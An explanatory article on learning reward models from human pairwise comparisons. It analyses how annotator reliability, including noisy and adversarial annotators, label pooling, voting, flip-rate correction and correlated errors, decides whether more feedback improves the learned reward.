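# Does more preference feedback help only when most annotators are reliable? Quantity and quality in learning from human comparisons

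## Learning a reward from comparisons by many annotators

Preference-based reward learning trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. These people, called annotators, are often contractors or crowdworkers hired through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. One annotator's judgment of one pair is called a comparison, or preference label. An algorithm uses many comparisons to learn how to score behaviour, then trains the system to score well. Engineers use the method for simulated robots, game-playing agents and language models. For language models, the two behaviours are two answers to the same prompt.

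In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, which somebody has to specify first. In a video game, the reward can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives harder examples, such as a robot that scrambles an egg or cleans a table. It is unclear how to specify the reward for these tasks, and a simple formula over the robot's sensors may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Demonstrations can help, but few people can demonstrate how to move a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Most people can, however, watch two short clips of its behaviour and say which looks better.

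Annotators could also give each clip a mark out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found it much harder to get consistent marks from people than consistent comparisons. On simulated robotics tasks, a model that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

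### From a comparison to a policy

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action. The 2017 procedure starts from an untrained policy and runs a loop, which later methods keep in outline:

1. The current policy acts, and the software picks two clips of what it did, each one or two seconds long in the original experiments.
2. An annotator watches both and picks the better one. The annotator may also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
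3. The software fits a reward model, a function that gives each behaviour a score, so that the scores agree as well as possible with the labels so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
5. The new policy behaves differently from the old one, so the software draws fresh pairs from the new behaviour and goes round again.

The reward model makes this practical because it can score all of a policy's practice, which may take thousands of hours, while people label under 1% of it. With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work.

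Skipping step 5 can weaken the reward model. When the same researchers collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. New queries during training fix this, but they also let the labels influence which behaviour the annotators see next. Bad labels early on can push the policy into a region where later labels, even accurate ones, are less informative.

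### The Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For clips, r_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over every step of clip A. If A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.5, the difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.22, or 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two ratings.

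Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the actual labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the annotator picks A in the example, the penalty is about 0.20. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is about 1.70, and its gradient with respect to the score difference is four and a half times as large. A surprising label therefore has a large effect, whether the reward model or the annotator is wrong.

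The formula describes people only roughly. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Knox and colleagues (2022) raised a deeper objection to summing rewards over a clip, and *SP3O* (2026) repeats it. Two clips can have the same sum and still not look equally good to a person, for example if one ends with the robot about to fall over.

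More importantly, the formula doesn't account for who gave the label. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, observe that most current methods treat feedback from many people as though it came from one. Even the 10% adjustment assumes that everyone makes mistakes equally often, so it cannot represent an annotator who is usually wrong. Differences between annotators may have mattered in the 2017 Atari experiments, where labels from real people often worked only about as well as 40% fewer labels from a flawless simulated annotator. The researchers listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason.

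### Reliable, noisy and adversarial annotators

An annotator's reliability is the chance of a right label minus the chance of a wrong one. It runs from 1 (always right) through 0 (no better than a coin) to −1 (always wrong). A reliable annotator has reliability above zero, a noisy annotator has reliability of about zero, and an adversarial annotator has reliability below zero. Here are three of them at work on the same five pairs of clips:

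| Pair | Better clip | Reliable annotator | Noisy annotator | Adversarial annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B |
| 2 | B | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | B | B |
| Right labels | | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If these proportions held over thousands of pairs, the reliable annotator would have a reliability of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the adversarial one −0.6. The noisy annotator got three of five labels right by flipping a coin, so five labels are far too few to tell random guessing from slight competence. The adversarial column is the reliable column with every letter swapped, and anyone who knew this could swap them back to get labels exactly as good as the reliable annotator's. No similar correction works for the noisy column, because its labels are random.

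The literature measures annotator reliability on several scales. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) uses the probability of a correct label, so its values of 1, 0.5 and 0 correspond to reliabilities of 1, 0 and −1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker a competency between −1 and 1 and multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by it. The probability of a correct label then depends on the pair as well as the worker, so competency has the same sign as reliability but generally not the same size. For example, a worker with competency 1 is right 82% of the time when the scores differ by 1.5, which is a reliability of about 0.64 on that pair, and the reliability is lower when the scores are closer.

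Real annotators seldom have a reliability near 1. Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.26. Some annotators are less reliable still. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) lists one who chose the left-hand option 96 times and never the right-hand one. If the better option appears equally often on each side, such a person is right half the time and has a reliability of zero. How common this is depends on the task. In a set of comparisons of reading difficulty, the same method flagged only 6 of 346 annotators for favouring one side.

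Feedback is anti-correlated when its labels are wrong more often than right. The word "adversarial" suggests sabotage, and some crowdworkers may intend it, but honest mistakes can produce the same labels. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, apply the word to anyone whose labels run backwards, "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". Chen and colleagues asked annotators which of two passages was harder to read. An annotator who thought the question was which was easier would get nearly every pair backwards. A web form that stores a click on the left clip as a vote for the right clip also reverses the labels, and the more careful the annotator, the closer the stored labels come to perfect anti-correlation (−1).

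An annotator can also give mostly wrong labels by using a different criterion. Suppose the trainers want a robot that runs fast, but one annotator favors a smooth gait. If the fast clips tend to look rough, that annotator's labels will oppose the trainers' goal on most pairs, despite careful attention. A label is "wrong" here if it opposes the reward that the trainers set out to learn, even if the annotator has not made a mistake.

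"Spammer", the other common word for a bad annotator, is less clearly defined. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) collects conflicting definitions, some requiring intent and a repeated pattern, others requiring randomness. Reliability depends on how many of an annotator's labels are right or wrong, regardless of motive.

### Three meanings of "more feedback"

The feedback budget is the total number of comparisons the trainers collect. They can use a bigger budget to compare more pairs, collect more labels per pair, or add more annotators, and these choices give different results.

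Collecting more pairs widens coverage, because each new comparison is between two behaviours that nobody has compared yet. If several annotators label the same pair instead, the trainers can take a vote and see which annotators keep disagreeing with each other. Chen and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a fixed budget of 4,000 labels on 100 objects and annotators who were right two-thirds of the time on average. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit put 85% of object pairs in the right order with 4,000 pairs and one label each, 80% with 400 pairs and ten labels each, and 75% with 200 pairs and twenty labels each. In the last case each object was compared with only about four others, so even very reliable results for those comparisons revealed little about how it ranked against the rest. A model that also estimated each annotator's quality was more accurate in every case, but its accuracy fell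 in the same order.

Adding annotators can reduce accuracy when the total number of comparisons is fixed. In a simulation with 25,000 comparisons of 200 items, Shejole and colleagues raised the number of workers from 500 to 8,000, and every method they tried became less accurate. Each worker's share fell from 50 comparisons to about three, which is very little evidence for judging whether a worker is reliable.

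Experiments often change two of these quantities together. In the simulated crowds of Chhan and colleagues, every member labels every pair, so increasing the crowd from 7 to 15 increases both the number of annotators and the number of labels per pair.

### The claim

The claim under examination comes from *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (January 2026). Their method learns a number for each annotator along with the reward model, and uses it to keep, ignore or reverse that annotator's labels. They tested it on a simulated walking task with different amounts of feedback and mixtures of annotators, and concluded that "quantity is not enough without quality". More comparisons help "when enough experts are reliable", they wrote, but when adversarial feedback dominates, performance may stay unstable or get worse as the data grow. They reported that their method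 can recover with enough feedback if "reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones", and that other mixtures "remain unstable".

"More" feedback here means more comparisons from a fixed group of annotators, each of whom labels their own pairs. These sentences don't include the word "only", but the contrast between mixtures that can recover and mixtures that stay unstable comes close to implying it. Two expressions in the claim need precise definitions before anyone can test it.

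On the wording above, a "reliable majority" means more reliable than adversarial annotators, not counting the noisy ones. A group of two reliable annotators, one adversarial and two noisy would qualify, although only 40% of the group is reliable. Chhan and colleagues require more, with at least 51% of the whole crowd sharing the same idea of good behaviour. Chen and colleagues instead require the annotators' average quality to be better than random when the fit starts from their usual assumption that every annotator is perfect.

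Most annotators can be reliable even when the average reliability is negative. For example, three annotators with a reliability of 0.1 and one with −0.9 have an average of −0.15. Uneven workloads can have a similar effect. If two annotators with reliability 0.6 label 100 pairs each and one with −0.6 labels 400, the adversarial annotator supplies two-thirds of the labels, and the average reliability weighted by number of labels is −0.2. Chen and colleagues limited each annotator in their real crowd to 40 judgments so that a few prolific annotators could not dominate.

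The other expression, "recovery", can mean that the reward model ranks behaviours correctly or that the policy ends up behaving well by the true reward. Hosseini and colleagues measure both, in different experiments. Their test for the reward model is a correlation above 0.5 between learned and true scores. This shows that the learned scores tend to rise with the true ones, but it is a lenient test. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of exactly 0.5 leaves a third of all pairs in the wrong order. Testing the policy is stricter, because training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, mistakes included. The endless rallies in Pong, for example, came from a reward model that was partly right. Even when the policy is good, it is unclear how long the recovery has to last, since some mixtures in the walking task did well at 5,000 comparisons and worse at 10,000.

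## What more comparisons do when every label counts equally

Most preference-based methods pool their labels, meaning they fit one reward model to all of them with equal weight. Whether more comparisons then help depends mainly on the average reliability of the labels (m). This is easiest to see in a vote on a single pair.

### A vote on one pair

Suppose n annotators independently label the same pair of clips and the trainers take a majority vote. If each right label scores +1 and each wrong label scores −1, an annotator's average score equals their reliability. The majority is right when the total score is above zero, and on average the total is n × m.

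The actual total differs from the expected total by chance, but the typical size of that difference grows only with the square root of n. Going from 100 labels to 400 quadruples the expected total and only doubles the typical difference. As n grows, the majority therefore becomes almost certain to be right if m is positive and almost certain to be wrong if m is negative. If m is zero, the expected total stays at zero and the vote remains about as good as a coin toss.

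Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average, turns this into a number. When m is positive,

P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−n m² / 2)

When m is negative, the same expression limits the chance that the majority is right. The next table shows how often the majority picks the better clip if each label comes from a random member of a large pool:

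| Labels on the pair | m = 0.3 | m = 0.12 | m = 0 | m = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 56% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 72% | 59% | 50% | 28% |
| 11 | 85% | 66% | 50% | 15% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 89% | 50% | 0.1% |

If three-quarters of the annotators are right 80% of the time and the rest are right 20% of the time, their reliabilities are 0.6 and −0.6, and the average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6)/4 = 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, 103 labels are enough to bring the error down to 1%, but the bound is loose, and about 55 would do in practice.

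If the mixture is reversed, so that three-quarters of the pool are right only 20% of the time, the average is −0.3 and the majority of 103 labels is wrong at least 99% of the time. A single label would be right 35% of the time, so trainers with this pool would do best to collect only one.

Noisy annotators don't pull the vote in either direction, but they increase the number of labels needed. Suppose a pool has five equal groups of annotators, who are right 80%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the time. The majority vote still favors the right answer, and the average reliability, m, is 0.12. The bound requires 640 labels to reach 1% error. Without the two noisy groups, m would be 0.2 and 231 labels would suffice. The difference is this large because the formula uses the square of m, so halving m quadruples the number of labels needed.

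### Counting heads and averaging reliability

In these mixtures, we can correctly predict whether more comparisons help by counting reliable and adversarial annotators, because reliable annotators are as far above chance as adversarial ones are below it, and both kinds label equally often. Otherwise, more comparisons can fail to help even when most annotators are reliable, or help even when most are adversarial.

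If three annotators are right 55% of the time and two are right 5% of the time, the average label is right only 35% of the time and m is −0.3. In a large pool with these proportions, more labels lead to the wrong answer, so a reliable majority is not enough to ensure that more labels help.

A reliable majority isn't necessary either. If two annotators are right 95% of the time and three are right 45% of the time, most annotators are adversarial. The average label is still right 65% of the time, because the three are only slightly worse than chance. So m is 0.3, and more labels lead to the right answer.

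Even when the count gives the right direction, a narrow majority of reliable labellers can require more labels than any realistic budget would cover. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) analyses crowds in which a share α of the labellers are perfect. The number of labels needed per item grows as 1/(α − 0.5)². If all the other labellers are always wrong, m equals 2α − 1, and this is the same law as before. By Hoeffding's inequality, reaching 1% error takes 37 labels per item when 75% of the labellers are perfect, 231 when 60% are, and about 23,000 when 51% are.

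A simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) gives a less extreme case. Simulated workers answered two-choice questions. Adversarial workers were right about 15% of the time, ordinary ones about 60% and experts about 85%, with ordinary workers the largest group. A plain majority vote with about 21 labels per question was right 71% of the time. If all questions had been equally hard, 21 independent labels would give that accuracy at an average reliability of about 0.12. The typical ordinary worker had a reliability of 0.2 before allowing for difficulty, so the adversarial workers and the harder questions probably made the vote much less accurate. Weighting each worker by past agreement with the crowd raised accuracy to 78% for about the same cost.

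Equal weights are often a poor choice. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, points out that majority voting implicitly assumes that annotators are equally reliable and independent. Pooling labels equally ignores any information about each annotator's reliability. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) shows that if the trainers knew every annotator's reliability, the best vote would even give adversarial annotators negative weights, which would reverse their labels.

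### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument about votes goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such jurors' votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

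Later mathematicians dropped the assumption that jurors are equally reliable. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) collects the main results. If the average juror's chance of being right stays at a fixed value above one half, the majority still converges on the right answer as the jury grows. The average may even fall towards one half, provided that its distance from one half, multiplied by √n, grows without limit. For annotators, this means that n m² must grow without limit, which is also the condition for the Hoeffding bound to go to zero.

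Voters' average accuracy determines which answer the majority settles on as the vote grows, but the mix of accuracies affects how quickly it does so. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström compare them with a jury that has the same average but whose members are right 100%, 100% and 10% of the time. This jury's majority is always right because the two perfect jurors outvote the third. For a given average above one half, a jury whose members are equally accurate has the lowest chance of a correct majority.

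Condorcet's other conclusion, that each enlargement helps, doesn't hold when jurors differ in competence. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the majority is more accurate than its average member under many mixtures of competence. It can still be less accurate than its best member. Suppose trainers have one annotator who is right 95% of the time and hire two more who are right 60% of the time. All three are reliable, but their majority vote is right only 82% of the time. It would take a majority vote of about 65 annotators who are each right 60% of the time to match the original annotator.

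Trainers who can enlarge a crowd only by accepting less skilled people face a trade-off that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in committees. A weaker member lowers the group's average skill but also makes it easier for the group to outvote individual mistakes, and either effect can be larger. When every label counts equally, adding people who are better than chance is guaranteed to improve the group's accuracy only in the long run, and only if the newcomers' accuracy doesn't keep falling toward chance.

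### From votes to a fitted reward model

Reward learning usually involves spreading labels over thousands of pairs and fitting scores to all of them at once, rather than relying on a vote about one pair. The annotators' average reliability still matters, because fitting the Bradley–Terry model means matching its predicted probabilities to the proportions in the labels.

For the earlier pair, with scores of 3.0 and 1.5, a careful annotator would prefer A 82% of the time. If labels are then flipped at a rate of ε, the chance that a label stays the same minus the chance that it flips is 1 − 2ε. This is the average reliability again, measured against the careful annotator's labels.

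At a flip rate of 20%, the share of labels for A falls from 82% to 69%, and the score gap that best fits this share is 0.80 instead of 1.5. At 50%, A gets half the labels and the fitted gap is zero. At 80%, A gets 31% of the labels and the fitted gap is −0.80. More comparisons make the estimate of each share more precise, so at a flip rate of 80% they bring the reward model's gap closer to −0.80, which puts A below B, and no closer to 1.5.

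Pooling the labels also hides differences in reliability between annotators. If annotators receive pairs at random and each pair gets one label, four annotators with flip rates of 20%, 20%, 20% and 80% produce the same kind of data as one annotator who flips 35% of the labels, and an ordinary fit treats the two cases identically.

Trainers who collect several labels on each pair can keep every label or replace each set with the majority's choice before fitting. Voting removes many random mistakes, but it also turns an 11–0 result and a 6–5 result into the same label, which discards a difference the Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate how far apart the scores are. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that keeping every label gives better estimates when the model describes the labelling process well. In standard cases the advantage grows with the square root of the number of labels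 per item. The majority vote is more robust when the model is wrong, which is a real possibility for Bradley–Terry.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that repeated labelling can improve both the labels and the model trained on them, "but not always". With noisy labels, it could be preferable to labelling each item once, even when labels were not especially cheap. In the ranking simulation by Chen and colleagues, adding more pairs worked better than adding more labels per pair. These results needn't conflict. When objects appear in several comparisons, a new pair also provides some evidence about the old pairs, whereas labelling a new isolated item doesn't help check the earlier labels.

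None of this helps if the average reliability is negative, and voting first makes the labels worse. At m = −0.3, a single label is right on 35% of pairs, while the majority of eleven labels is right on only 15%. The trainers would pay eleven times as much per pair for a dataset that looks cleaner but has more wrong labels.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If trainers know how often labels flip, they can correct the fit without knowing which labels are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was.

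Their correction changes the penalty for each label:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the label as given − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

In the example above, the ordinary penalty is 0.20 for label A and 1.70 for label B. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.30 and 2.20. If the clean label is A, the dataset contains A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which is the ordinary penalty for the clean label. The errors cancel on average, although individual labels still distort the fit.

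The correction has a cost in precision. The two ordinary penalties are 1.5 apart and the corrected ones 2.5 apart, so each label adds more random variation. The ratio is 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.67 here, and the same factor appears in the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove. For a model with d parameters and n comparisons, the bound is proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

The trainers therefore need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as with clean labels. That is 11 times as many at a flip rate of 35%, 69 times at 44% and 2,500 times at 49%. These rates correspond to average reliabilities of 0.3, 0.12 and 0.02, and the number of comparisons needed again grows with the inverse square of average reliability.

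The theorem covers flip rates below one half and assumes that the trainers know the rate, although Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Its guarantee for the final policy also requires a fairly simple model and a starting policy whose answers cover the relevant features well. The algebra also works for known rates above one half, though it is difficult to know which rate applies. At 80%, for example, the divisor is negative and the formula becomes the correction for a 20% rate with every label reversed.

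Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a GPT-2 language model to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons after flipping 40% of the labels at random, which leaves an average reliability of 0.2. Ordinary DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 with clean labels. With the flipped labels, it dropped to 0.72 after 400 training steps and recovered to 0.88 after 1,000, while the corrected version stayed at 0.99.

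They also trained a separate reward model and then optimized a policy against it, which is closer to the 2017 procedure. The policy scored 0.78 with ordinary fitting and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Both tests fit the argument so far. At a reliability of 0.2, pooled labels still favour the better answer on average, and correcting for a known flip rate recovers much of the performance lost to noise. But the researchers chose the flip rate and applied it equally to every pair, so the flips favoured no particular kind of answer. Real mistakes can be less evenly spread, and then a positive average reliability may not be enough.

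### Errors that annotators share

The calculations for votes assume that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Annotators who never meet can still violate this assumption, because they watch the same clips, read the same instructions and often share the same habits of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that secret ballots don't remove the correlation they create.

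A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. If any two votes have correlation r, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent votes. This is the effective number of votes. With r = 0.1, 100 votes count as about 9, and 10,000 count as slightly less than 10. However many annotators the trainers add, the effective number can't pass 1/r.

The effective number measures how precise the average vote is, so it doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right. Arrhenius and Markström give a theorem from Ladha (1992) that sets a minimum for the majority's accuracy. For jurors who are right 65% of the time, the theorem guarantees at least 91% accuracy from 100 independent votes. If the votes have a correlation of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 48%, and more votes never raise it above 50%. The true accuracy can be much higher. In one contrived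 arrangement, a bare majority of the jurors is right every time, so the group never errs, even though the guarantee shrinks to zero as the jury grows. Correlation therefore weakens the case for trusting a large vote but doesn't prove that the vote is unreliable.

The majority vote usually goes wrong because some pairs mislead most annotators. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the camera angle hides a stumble. Overall, each is right 75% of the time, for an average reliability of 0.5. If that 75% held on every pair and errors were independent, a few dozen labels per pair would make the vote nearly perfect.

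Here the vote converges on the right answer for 90% of the pairs and on the wrong answer for the other 10%, so adding annotators cannot raise its accuracy above 90%. The correlation between two annotators' errors across the whole dataset is only 0.12, small enough for a trainer to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that the limit on the vote's accuracy is the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they are neutral.

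Condorcet's theorem requires annotators to make independent errors and to be better than chance under the same description of the problem, and realistic problems seldom meet both conditions. Across all pairs, annotators may well be better than chance, but their errors are correlated. For a single pair with its particular camera angle, the errors may be independent, but then the annotators may be worse than chance.

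Copying has a similar effect. The encyclopedia describes a model with an opinion leader, whose judgment each voter copies with some probability q. Suppose the leader's judgment and each voter's own judgment are right 65% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by judging independently and correctly, which happens with probability (1 − q) × 0.65. Once q exceeds 23%, this probability falls below one half, and the majority vote of a large group almost always matches the leader's judgment. The vote is then right about 65% of the time, no better than one annotator. A chatbot could also be the leader. If enough contractors take their answers from the same one, the majority label will almost always be the chatbot's answer, however many contractors the trainers pay.

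### Corrupted labels that fall on chosen pairs

Average reliability also doesn't determine which pairs get the wrong labels. Suppose each pair has five labels, and 80% of the labels in the dataset come from people who are always right and 20% from people who are always wrong, so that m is 0.6. If the wrong labels are spread at random, the majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs. If the people who give them can choose their pairs, they can form a majority of three on a third of all pairs and reverse the result.

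More labels per pair widen the difference between these two cases. With 101 labels on each pair, random placement causes practically no wrong majorities, but a coordinated group that supplies a fifth of the labels can still reverse almost 40% of the pairs by placing 51 labels on each. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this proportion if the group's share of the labels stays the same. This can also happen without coordination, because annotators who pick their own tasks may cluster on one kind of clip and all misread it in the same way.

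Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what such errors can cost a policy that learns from comparisons as it goes. In each round of practice, the system produces one stretch of behaviour, and several sources compare it with behaviour from a fixed reference policy. The sources can be annotators, experts or other models. The results use four quantities:

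- K is the number of rounds, so more rounds mean more pairs.
- M is the number of sources, each of which labels every pair. It is unrelated to the average reliability m.
- w limits how far each source may stray from an ideal judge. In each round, take the difference between the source's probability of preferring the new behaviour and the ideal judge's probability. Added up over all K rounds, these differences may not exceed w.
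- Regret is the total shortfall of the policies used along the way. The shortfall in one round is how much less often the ideal judge would prefer the current policy's behaviour to the reference, compared with the best possible policy.

If the system already knows how its environment responds to actions, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(K/M) + w, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward. The first term comes from random mistakes and shrinks as the number of sources, M, grows, but the second comes from systematic deviations, and adding sources doesn't reduce it. If K = 10,000 and w = 50, going from 4 sources to 400 cuts the first term from 50 to 5 and leaves the second at 50, so the total falls only from 100 to 55. These figures show only how the terms scale, since the omitted factors may be large.

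Shi and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of the order of the larger term, √(K/M) or w, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. For the w part, they construct a choice between two actions, one slightly better than the reference and the other equal to it, where every source labels by tossing a fair coin. The better action's advantage is small enough for these random labels to stay within the limit w. However many sources there are, the labels look the same whichever action is better, so the system chooses wrongly half the time on average and its regret grows in proportion to w.

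Pooling all labels with equal weight can do much worse. Shi and colleagues consider a learner that does this and allows only for random error when it calculates its uncertainty. On some problems, its regret reaches the order of w√K, up to a maximum of K. For the numbers above, that is 5,000, against 100 for their algorithm with 4 sources. Averaging the M labels in each round reduces their random variation but leaves any deviation that all the sources share. Meanwhile, the learner's estimated margin of error shrinks until it excludes the truth, and the learner then keeps choosing behaviour that only the biased estimate favours.

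Their own algorithm gives less weight to rounds where its predictions are still uncertain, because a few bad labels can distort the fit most when there is little other evidence. The algorithm must be given an upper limit on w in advance, and its guarantee doesn't hold if the true w is higher.

Additional sources help even this algorithm less when it also has to learn how the environment responds. That part of the regret grows with √K, and increasing M doesn't reduce it. One stretch of behaviour gives the system only one example of what its actions lead to, even if it has a hundred labels, so the system needs more pairs to learn about the environment.

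If the labels deviate from the ideal by a fixed average amount, w grows in proportion to K. Shi and colleagues conclude that no method can then guarantee that the average shortfall per round goes to zero on every problem within the limit. This does not contradict the voting argument for a reliable majority, because w can grow with K even when most annotators are reliable. The limit w applies to each source separately, so one permanently adversarial annotator among a hundred good ones is enough. It also counts harmless deviations. For example, a 20% flip rate lowers the earlier preference for A from 82% to 69%, a deviation of 13 percentage points in every such round, but A stays ahead.

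If errors are independent and average reliability is positive on every pair, more labels do lead to the right order, even when w is very large. The worst case arises when the deviations can fall on pairs where they hide or reverse the better choice. Trainers who pool their labels therefore need average reliability to be positive on the kinds of pairs that decide between policies, not just over the whole dataset.

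## Estimating who is reliable, and why data alone cannot fix the direction

Most datasets record who gave each label, but pooling the labels ignores this. Suppose two annotators agree with each other on most pairs, while a third consistently disagrees with both. In a pooled fit, the third annotator's labels cancel some of the others. A model with a separate parameter for each annotator can use the pattern of disagreement instead. If the third annotator's labels are reversed, the model can flip them and learn as much from them as from the other annotators' labels. But the pattern would look the same if the third annotator were right and the other two were wrong.

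### Two models of an annotator

Two standard models describe how an annotator turns the score difference d = r_A − r_B into a label. Both use the logistic function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), which is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A.

In the correctness channel, the annotator judges the pair as Bradley–Terry describes, then reports that judgment with probability c and the opposite with probability 1 − c:

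P(annotator prefers A) = c × σ(d) + (1 − c) × σ(−d)

The idea goes back to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for combining clinicians' judgments of patients. They estimated a table for each clinician of how often that clinician gave each label for each true condition. If there are only two labels and errors are equally frequent in both directions, the table reduces to the single number c. Chen and colleagues put this number into the Bradley–Terry formula and named the result Crowd-BT. When c is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the scores. When c is 0, each label counts as the opposite label from a perfect annotator.

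The other model multiplies the score difference by a signed trust, t:

P(annotator prefers A) = σ(t × d)

Positive trust keeps an annotator's labels, zero trust ignores them and negative trust reverses them. Whitehill and colleagues used this form in GLAD, a method for sorting images into two categories, with d replaced by a positive number for how easy each image is. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to comparisons and called it the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model. In this model, each annotator perceives an item's score with some random error, and higher trust means a smaller error. An adversarial annotator behaves as if high scores were low and low scores high, which is the same as having negative trust. The algorithm can therefore adjust one number per annotator instead of testing every possible division of the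 crowd into honest and adversarial members.

The two models differ most on obvious pairs, as these probabilities of preferring the better clip show:

| Annotator | d = 0.5 | d = 1.5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (c = 1 or t = 1) | 62% | 82% | 99.8% |
| Channel, c = 0.8 | 57% | 69% | 80% |
| Signed trust, t = 0.54 | 57% | 69% | 96% |
| Channel, c = 0.2 | 43% | 31% | 20% |
| Signed trust, t = −0.54 | 43% | 31% | 4% |

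The channel fits an annotator who hits the wrong button one time in five, even on easy pairs, while signed trust better fits one who has trouble seeing small differences.

Fitting either model usually means alternating between scores and annotators:

1. Give every annotator the same positive value and fit the scores.
2. Hold the scores fixed and adjust each annotator's c or t to match how often their labels agree with the scores.
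3. Refit the scores with the new values, and repeat until little changes.

Jin and colleagues show that for signed trust, each half of this problem is convex, so it has no false optima to get stuck in. The joint problem is not convex, and they guarantee that the procedure converges to the truth only if it starts close enough.

### What reversal saves

In the earlier voting example, where three-quarters of the annotators were right 80% of the time and the rest 20%, Hoeffding's inequality gave a requirement of 103 pooled labels for 1% error. If the trainers reverse every label from the adversarial quarter, all labels are right 80% of the time. The average reliability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and 26 labels are enough. Discarding the adversarial labels also works, but the trainers then have to collect about 35 labels to keep 26.

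The saving follows a general rule. Suppose the trainers know each annotator's reliability and multiply each label by it, including the minus sign. If every group supplies its exact share of the n labels, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

P(weighted vote is wrong) ≤ exp(−n s / 2)

where s is the average of the squared reliabilities. The pooled bound had m², the square of the average, in the same place. The average of the squares is never smaller, and it is much larger when annotators differ a lot. For the crowd with five equal groups who are right 80%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the time, m² is 0.0144 and s is 0.216, so the requirement drops from 640 labels to 43.

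Because squares can't be negative, s is positive unless every annotator is noisy. So if the trainers know how reliable each annotator is, more labels lead to the right answer even when most annotators are adversarial.

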